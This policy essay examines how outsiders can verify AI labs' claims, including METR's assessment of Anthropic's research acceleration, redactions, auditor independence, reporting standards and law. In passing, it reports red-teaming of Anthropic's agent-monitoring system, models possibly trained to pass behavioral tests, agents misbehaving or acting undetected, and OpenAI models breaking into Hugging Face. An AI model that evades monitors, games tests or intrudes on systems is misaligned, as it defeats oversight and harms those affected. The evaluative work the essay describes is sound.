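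A model that refuses a dangerous question may still be able to answer it, so testers need a version without the usual refusals and filters to measure its ability. With an unfiltered version of Claude Fable 5, for example, testers could have measured how well the model answered the GPQA-Diamond questions that its filters blocked. To measure how much help an ordinary user could get, testers instead have to try to get past the safeguards on the public version.

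Governments have received several of these kinds of access. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US agency now called CAISI access to major new models before and after release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) reports that UK AISI received non-public details of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, as well as models without the usual refusals. CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

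Government testers can also draw on classified knowledge, for instance about nuclear weapons. But the public can't check a conclusion that depends on it, and a government may have its own reasons to publish some results and not others.

Of these arrangements, only access to internal data and staff can show how a company uses models it has not released. METR tried this in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in a pilot study of whether AI agents working inside the companies might act against them. METR said the companies let it test internal models and read the models' written reasoning. Each company could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but none could edit the findings. METR stated in the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted.

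### How fast is Anthropic improving its models?

METR's next study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI is accelerating AI research and development at Anthropic. If models help build their successors, a company could develop new generations faster than outsiders can assess them.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the estimate from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyze data.

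*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. METR therefore relied on Anthropic's own scores for those models. It could question the staff who understood the scores but could not rerun the tests.

METR's main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score had grown in two periods:

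acceleration = growth per month since October 2025 / growth per month from March 2024 to October 2025

A result of 2 means that Anthropic now makes as much progress in a year as it used to make in two.

| Analysis | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main AECI analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgment of most of the METR team | about 2 |

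The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate also depends on assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed. According to Brinsa, METR said most alternatives fit the data about equally well. METR's overall judgment also draws on evidence it could not publish. It said an acceleration closer to 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it.

METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do. All these figures concern well-specified tasks, so they are weaker evidence about open-ended work.

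Internal access changed what METR could conclude. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models' scores alone fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with no lasting change of pace. Scores for unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible. METR could date those models by when most Anthropic employees gained access to them.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

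METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration in Anthropic's progress. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though it thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

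In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains how a speedup that large could be compatible with only a doubling of progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

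Suppose progress is the sum of growth in computing power, *c*, and growth from better methods, *s*. If total progress doubles while *c* stays the same, progress from better methods must grow by a factor of

(2(*c* + *s*) − *c*) / *s* = 2 + *c*/*s*

That is 2.5 if methods used to contribute twice as much as computing power, and 3 if the two contributed equally. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

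Better methods require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, researchers' work has to increase by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The agreement with the polls is suggestive, but it depends on a simple model with assumed weights, and people often misjudge how much a tool speeds them up.

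### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, but METR was allowed to say whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing material. METR reported that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

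Cotra says the redactions include METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI, and Mowshowitz says they include METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR reported finding no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers can therefore examine part of the case that progress has sped up, but very little of the case for what is causing it or whether it will continue.

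Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers' work. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. METR said that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal" (quoted in Brinsa).

Elected officials could not see the evidence either. On November 27 Liam Byrne, who chairs a House of Commons committee on business and technology, wrote to Anthropic about the assessment. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. White called the difficulty of verifying METR's work a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Mowshowitz backs a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that the US Congress subpoena the full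 report.

White also wrote that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions. This lends the conclusions some support, because Anthropic has seen all the evidence. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and fast progress may appeal to investors. A second outside evaluator with access to the same evidence would be a better check on METR's judgment, and would not require Anthropic to publish anything more.

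### A risk report that understated the acceleration

Labs' statements can also claim too little. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (quoted in Brinsa). METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed two.

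METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. That is less than two, but measurements of this kind aren't precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a factor of two. By Cotra's summary, the company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI could plausibly be the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

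Anthropic's filings for its share sale qualified its public statement about three months after it appeared. In early November, the company wrote that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. By November 10, an amended filing said the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

METR had also criticized the previous report, from February 2026, writing in May that it did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research (METR, 2026). Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and coarse to provide much evidence about the level of risk.

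Readers of the public August report could not have known that the private version used more doubtful wording. METR needed little time or technical skill to compare the two versions, but it did need access to the private one.

### METR's proposal for regular assessments

METR wants such assessments to become routine. It proposes that developers work with it to produce and share evidence about the risk of losing control of AI systems. The work would have three parts. The first would examine incidents in which a developer's own agents misbehaved, and whether training might be hiding evidence of worse problems. The second would assess whether those agents could cause serious harm without being caught. The third would measure how much AI is speeding up the developer's progress, as METR did at Anthropic.

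Repeated assessments can show a trend rather than a single level, provided the evaluators use the same method and the company supplies the same data each time. Comparable assessments of several companies would also help explain why METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included other developers' models. In a progress report, METR (2025) described plans for its work to inform both companies' risk management and governments' tracking of risks.

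The methods are still immature, though. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies do not make standardized claims about risk that an auditor could check. There is also no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Models may do well on a behavioral test because the company trained them, on purpose or not, to pass such tests. Cotra therefore wants more of the evidence to be public, so that researchers who disagree can argue about it and develop standards, work that a private assessment leaves to a handful of people.

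### Why labs limit access

Security is one reason to limit outsiders' access. Every outsider with access to an unreleased model or a confidential document is another target for thieves. In March 2026, for example, attackers stole a key from METR that let them use public models at its expense. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes neither group obtained sensitive information and says it has since spent more on security.

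METR protects confidential information mainly by limiting who can see it. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed (METR, 2026). Evaluators can also work on the company's own equipment, as some METR staff now do at Anthropic, so that fewer files leave the company.

The other main reason is that the information is valuable. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some of it could help malicious actors, and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of compute and training. Anthropic's argument about competitors is strongest when the evidence would show them how to copy its work. For example, a document that shows which research tasks AI now does well, and how, might help a rival do the same. But the company decides which information falls into this category, and it benefits from keeping that information secret.

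On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's. They have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its own staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, quotes Anthropic as saying that it can't veto publication. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

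These terms are narrower than those for the November assessment, which let Anthropic remove anything that was not public. Their effect will depend on how Anthropic interprets the categories, since evidence about why research is speeding up may well involve model architecture. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face cautions that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

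### Pressures on independence

METR depends on the labs for access but not for money. A lab can end a voluntary arrangement after a report it dislikes. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, and it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. Anthropic has compared its arrangement to banking, where government examiners work inside the largest banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff, and cites METR's disclosure that some of them have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a building with some lab staff. Gyges thinks METR might have to recuse itself under the standards that apply to accountants.

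The comparison with bank examiners fails for the reason Gyges gives, but METR's record counts against the stronger suggestion that its reviews are worthless. METR published its criticism of Anthropic's February report in May, and Anthropic gave it more access in August. One company's tolerance of criticism is limited evidence, however. Outsiders can't see the criticisms an evaluator softened, and a company that expects a bad review can decline to take part.

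Non-disclosure terms can be more restrictive than Anthropic's. In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had required review and approval of the text. METR said this was not true of any of its other published reports. Readers can take such a restriction into account only if the evaluator is allowed to disclose it.

Time is another constraint. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days for some safety tests that had once taken months. Short tests can find problems. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities, and a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI also found some. They are much worse at showing that no problem exists. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *q* of runs, the chance that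 *n* independent runs all look clean is

(1 − *q*)^*n*

If a behavior occurs once in 1,000 runs, a test of 100 runs will miss it about 90% of the time. Reducing the chance of a miss to 5% takes about 3,000 runs.

Evaluators who want inside information about a company also depend on what its employees feel free to tell them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety, the Associated Press reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

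Korbak said the company had objected to the manner of communication with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the investigation's findings and the messages. A company may have good reason to punish the release of secrets, even to a trusted evaluator. But employees at any lab who don't know what they're allowed to share will probably say less, which makes interviews with them less useful to an evaluator. Clear written rules about what staff may tell an evaluator would protect both the employees and the company's secrets.

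### Outside auditors by December 31

On December 3, 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The dates put into practice the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on September 29. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.)

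Under the schedule, the companies choose auditors a month before the standards are due. An auditor hired in December may therefore have to agree on fees, access and scope before knowing what standards it will apply. An audit of internal controls could also be quite different from a test of capability claims. It might establish that a company follows its own procedure for approving a benchmark score without checking whether the score is right.

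Deadlines alone leave open the terms that determined what METR could tell the public about Anthropic. These include whether auditors may see unreleased models and training data, whether they may publish, what the company may redact, and what happens if it ignores their findings. Because the commitments are voluntary, it also matters whether a company can replace an auditor whose conclusions it dislikes.

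It is also unclear who would qualify. Anthropic describes the pledge as a promise to partner with independent "auditors or evaluators", and says that an evaluator should not hold shares in the company it evaluates. Anthropic already works with METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. If the pledge requires a company to hire its auditor, METR would have to give up its rule against taking payment to fill the role.

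## What should labs publish, and how should policymakers weigh it?

Labs should publish each capability claim with the details outsiders need to check it. In most of the disputed cases, this would have taken a few extra sentences, yet readers could have verified only 21% of the claims in Chaudhury's audit. Policymakers don't need the same proof for every decision. They can base a cheap, easily reversed precaution on an unchecked claim, but they should not base an expensive or permanent measure on one.

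### Seven rules and the failures they would have caught

| What the lab publishes | A failure this would have caught | A failure it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version and test setup | OpenAI's FrontierMath score for a version of o3 it did not release | Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam |
| Number of attempts | The unknown number of failures behind OpenAI's August proofs | A false proof that looks finished |
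| Search of earlier work | The ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems | Microsoft's "novel" compound, which its own search did not recognize |
| Funding and access to test data | OpenAI's payment for FrontierMath | Any influence of Buckmaster's drafts on OpenAI's proof |
| Scores on held-out questions | Leaked answers in SWE-bench Verified | The wrong comparison group for GPT-4's bar exam score |
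| Dated corrections | The changing scores in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra post | Mistakes that nobody notices |
| Level of outside checking | OpenAI's use of its own graders for the Olympiad | Mistakes that the checkers also make |

The number of attempts is the hardest of these to define. The group that proved the Navier–Stokes theorem had about 10,000 agents working at once, and a lab could call that one attempt or 10,000. A useful statement would give the number of problems tried, the runs per problem and the total computing cost. Anthropic did something similar for the OpenBSD flaw it reported. A lab could also publish a hash of its list of problems before starting, so that it couldn't later shorten the list without being noticed.

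A lab that reports finding nothing in a literature search should say where and when it searched, and name the closest earlier results. When a lab corrects a figure, it should leave the old one visible and give the date and reason for the change, rather than delete the claim, as Kevin Weil did with his post about the Erdős problems.

A lab can follow most of these rules alone, but held-out testing requires someone else to write the questions and keep them secret.

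### Stating how much outsiders have checked

"Verified in Lean" can mean several things, so *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) proposes giving each theorem two grades from 0 to 4, a technical level and a credited level. The technical level measures how complete the Lean proof is. Level 1 is a statement with no finished proof, level 2 a proof that depends on unfinished parts, and level 3 a complete proof. Level 4 also requires review by the maintainers of Lean's main library. The credited level can't be higher than the technical level, and it drops if the Lean statement is weaker than the original claim.

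The inequality √(*ab*) ≤ (*a* + *b*)/2 holds for all numbers *a* and *b* that are at least 0. Suppose an AI model encodes and proves this theorem only for numbers that are at least 1. The technical level is 3, but the credited level is 0 because the proof doesn't cover numbers such as 1/2.

Mickus and Petkevičius applied the scale to a project that seeks faster ways to multiply large whole numbers. The project's website marked five of its ten goals as proved, but only three of those proofs established the full claim. The other two covered particular constants. In a separate session, the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced 21 theorems that Lean accepted, none of which advanced the open problem it was working on. A count of verified theorems can therefore be a poor measure of progress. The audit is also limited because Mickus and Petkevičius relied on the website's record that the proofs had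 passed and did not rerun them.

Labs could make the same kind of statement about other claims by saying which part outsiders checked, who those outsiders were and what they could see. One sentence naming the graders would have been enough for readers to know whether Claude Fable 5.2's score on the Remote Labor Index was a third-party result.

### Reporting standards for benchmarks

Researchers have proposed many forms for reporting test results, but few have caught on, partly because people have to fill them in by hand. Reuel and colleagues' Evaluation Cards instead collect published information automatically, and are useful even when only partly filled. Each card shows which benchmark, subset and scoring rule produced a score, and flags missing settings and any result that only one party has reported.

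The cards show that at least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and that the typical benchmark had documentation for only 10.7% of the fields on its card. But a card can't include a setting that the lab didn't disclose. Someone the lab needs, such as a conference, a customer or a government, has to insist that the lab disclose it.

### The proposal for NeurIPS

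NeurIPS is one of the main conferences on machine learning. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, by four Oxford researchers, proposes that it make authors list every safety claim in a paper. They would state which version of the model they tested and under what conditions, then assign each claim to one of three tiers:

- Public: anyone can get the materials and repeat the test.
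- Controlled: a confidential panel examines the materials and publishes a statement on whether they are adequate.
- Restricted: no outsider sees the materials, so the paper can mention the claim as background but can't use it to argue that a model is safe.

The proposal includes a hypothetical paper about a model's refusal to help with weapons. The paper's result on 2,400 secret prompts goes to the panel, while everyone can see its public benchmark score. Its report of 90 days without an escalation in incidents counts only as background.

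NeurIPS would start with a checklist in the first year and test the panel on at most five papers in the second. From the third year, papers would carry a label showing their tier. Authors would have to revise a paper if their reason for secrecy was inadequate, and would face rejection if they gave the reason in bad faith.

The proposal addresses the objection that some tests are too dangerous to publish by pointing out that medical ethics boards and security teams already review secret material. To limit labs' influence on the panel, it would give members fixed terms and require them to step aside if they have worked with the authors in the past five years. Both answers are reasonable, although few people have the necessary expertise and many of them have ties to labs.

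Another objection is that labs don't need NeurIPS. The reply to this one, that labs want the prestige of peer review, is weaker. Labs now rely mainly on press releases and blogs, as Baack and colleagues found, and a conference can't control those.

The proposal also excludes scores that aren't used to argue for a safety decision, so it would not have applied to o3's FrontierMath result. Its list of claims and three tiers are more useful as a template that a government or large customer could apply to any announcement.

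### What mathematicians have asked for

On June 2, 2026, a working group of mathematicians and other scholars published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026). The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. It calls on mathematicians to disclose the AI tools and computing power they use, to look for the sources of an AI system's ideas, and to say so when they can't find them. It also says that results should appear in peer-reviewed publications, with press releases and blog posts only as support, and that companies working with mathematicians should meet the same standards.

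*The Leiden Declaration*, a post by the blogger profbachman, describes the declaration as essentially an affirmation of long-established norms. Following those norms would have prevented several of the disputes over credit. But peer review is too slow to be the only test of whether a result is true. Volunteers confirmed the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about a day, when there was no paper to review. For such results, the lab should publish the complete evidence at once and leave judgments of novelty and importance to slower review.

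Under the heading "Don't believe the hype", Alper and colleagues also advise policymakers to consult experts instead of relying on press releases, because companies have a commercial reason to overstate what their products can do. Michael Harris of Columbia University, a member of the group, told AFP that labs are using mathematics to attract investment, according to The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026).

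The advice is sound for claims about importance and general usefulness, but it would have misled anyone who took it as a reason to doubt later results such as the Jacobian counterexample.

Some mathematicians object even to correct results, and better evidence would not address their objection. In September, 25 Fields Medal winners warned of a "severe misalignment" between AI companies' goals and those of mathematics. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that they argue mass-produced proofs endanger human understanding.

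The clearest breach of the publication rules came ten days later, on September 21, when OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced that a model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. OpenAI did not release most of its results until October 6, so outsiders had almost nothing to check for 15 days.

OpenAI asked some mathematicians to form an advisory board, but they instead set up AGMAI, an unpaid, independent group of nine. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, says the members accepted no limits on their public statements apart from confidentiality. The group asked mathematicians how labs should release results and received more than 600 replies. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), AGMAI also asked labs to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use.

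If labs published only results from public models, outsiders could measure how often those models succeed, which they can't learn from a published proof. But labs would then have to release their strongest models early or hold back results that anyone can check without the model. Publishing the number of attempts would provide some of the same information with much smaller drawbacks.

OpenAI tried another approach on October 26. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". OpenAI asked outside experts to advise on how to release three new results and to organize groups to study them. This should help people understand the work, but because OpenAI approached the experts itself, readers also need to know who they are and which parts they checked.

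### What the law requires

The main AI laws in Europe, California and New York don't require a lab to prove that its model solved a conjecture or set a benchmark record. Their rules on evidence concern serious risks, though general laws against misleading customers and investors still apply to other claims.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
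| Evidence | Tests of the most advanced models by state-of-the-art methods | Public summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk | Published safety plans and reports of incidents |
| Who may check | The EU's AI Office and experts it appoints | Outside evaluators, if the developer invites them | A new state office, with powers mainly over reporting |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

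The EU has the strongest powers to verify labs' claims. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office can demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese news report). It can also restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The office sent its first requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for providers of models that pose "systemic risk" (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The law presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold for a frontier model.

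Providers can follow the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, or show that they comply in another way. Under the code, providers of the most advanced models run their own tests and also arrange independent outside ones. They can skip the outside tests if a model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator.

SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but doesn't require them to use any. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those a developer makes reasonably and in good faith. Developers may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details from what they publish, but they must keep the unredacted version for five years, so an investigator could later compare the two versions, as METR did with Anthropic's August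 risk report.

New York's legislators passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 than the one that became law. It required developers to keep test records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

Regulators also need staff to use their legal powers. The EU's evaluation unit has 36, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In July, just before the new powers took effect, OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the law, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

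### How much proof does a decision need?

Suppose a lab claims that its new model can break into a control system that power companies use. A regulator believes 60% of such claims are true. An outside test passes 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones.

Of 100 such claims, 60 are true and 54 of those pass. The other 40 are false, and 8 of those pass. So 54 of the 62 claims that pass (87%) are true, as are 6 of the 38 that fail (16%). If a claim also passed a second test with independent errors, the probability that it is true would rise from 87% to about 97%. A second test that used the same leaked questions as the first would add much less.

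These numbers are invented, but they show when a test is worth waiting for. If a precaution costs *C* and prevents damage of *L* when the claim is true, it pays on average when the probability *p* that the claim is true meets this condition:

*p* > *C*/*L*

Suppose a true claim would mean $100 million in damage, which any of three precautions would prevent.

| Precaution | Cost | Confidence needed | Before the test (60%) | After a pass (87%) | After a failure (16%) |
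|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell companies to watch for break-ins | $5 million | 5% | Act | Act | Act |
| Disconnect the systems for a while | $50 million | 50% | Act | Act | Don't act |
| Replace the systems | $75 million | 75% | Don't act | Act | Don't act |

The regulator should issue the warning immediately, because no test result would change that decision. Replacing the systems without a test would lose $15 million on average. Replacing them only after a pass would gain $7.5 million, so the regulator could reasonably pay up to that amount for the test.

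### When verification comes too late

The argument against waiting for a careful check is that it can arrive after the damage, especially when models improve quickly. US officials called in bank leaders over Mythos Preview in April 2026, about two months before outsiders confirmed the large improvement in its ability to write exploits. METR's study of Anthropic took eleven weeks, and a lab might finish a stronger model in that time. Labs also sometimes understate what is happening, as Anthropic did in August, so a policymaker who discounts every announcement may do too little.

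The same calculation can include the cost of delay. Disconnecting the systems immediately gains $10 million on average. Waiting for the test and disconnecting them only after a pass gains $23 million if the delay does no harm. But if waiting loses more than about 24% of the precaution's benefit, acting immediately is better.

The case for acting early is stronger if the decision can be reversed. Suppose the regulator can disconnect the systems now and, if the claim later fails the test, recover $40 million of the cost by reconnecting them. The average gain from starting immediately then rises to $19.2 million, including cases where a true claim fails the test. Waiting is better only if it loses less than about 7% of the benefit.

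This supports early action that officials can undo, such as the April meeting with the banks, which had very little downside. It supports permanent measures much less. Urgency doesn't make a claim more likely to be true, and a permanent rule based on one model may soon be out of date. Officials can instead adopt a temporary measure that expires after, say, 90 days unless an outside check supports the claim.

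### What checking would cost

Expert time is the scarcest resource. *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* (Sloman, 2026) reports that journal editors already receive more AI-written proofs than they can vet. OpenAI's 722 October manuscripts would need 1,444 to 2,166 reviews if each had two or three referees, as in First Proof's June test.

Lean can do some of the checking. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), which presents recommendations from 32 mathematicians, supports formal proof as a supplement to existing practice. It also recommends that universities change their incentives to reward more kinds of scholarly work. Because experts still can't check everything, they should prioritize claims that expensive decisions depend on and check a random sample of the rest, so that labs can't predict which claims will escape scrutiny.

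Secrecy limits who can check a lab's claims. When a review is confidential, the public has to trust the reviewers' judgment. This would apply to METR's proposed regular assessments and to the outside auditors that six companies have promised to hire.

Labs can follow most of the seven rules without delaying an announcement. A lab already knows which model it tested, how many problems it tried and who paid for the benchmark. It can announce a result immediately and state that no outsider has checked it yet. A good literature search takes longer, but a lab can post a preliminary one and update it.

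Strict rules could also lead labs to publish less. A lab that reports 4,000 attempts risks headlines about its failures, while a rival that reports only successes looks better. Readers can reduce this advantage by assuming that a lab that gives no number needed many attempts, which gives labs that needed few a reason to say so.

That pressure doesn't work on a lab that makes no announcement. Governments need to know about a dangerous ability whether or not the lab announces it, so they can't rely on publication rules alone. The EU can demand documents and test models regardless of what a company announces.
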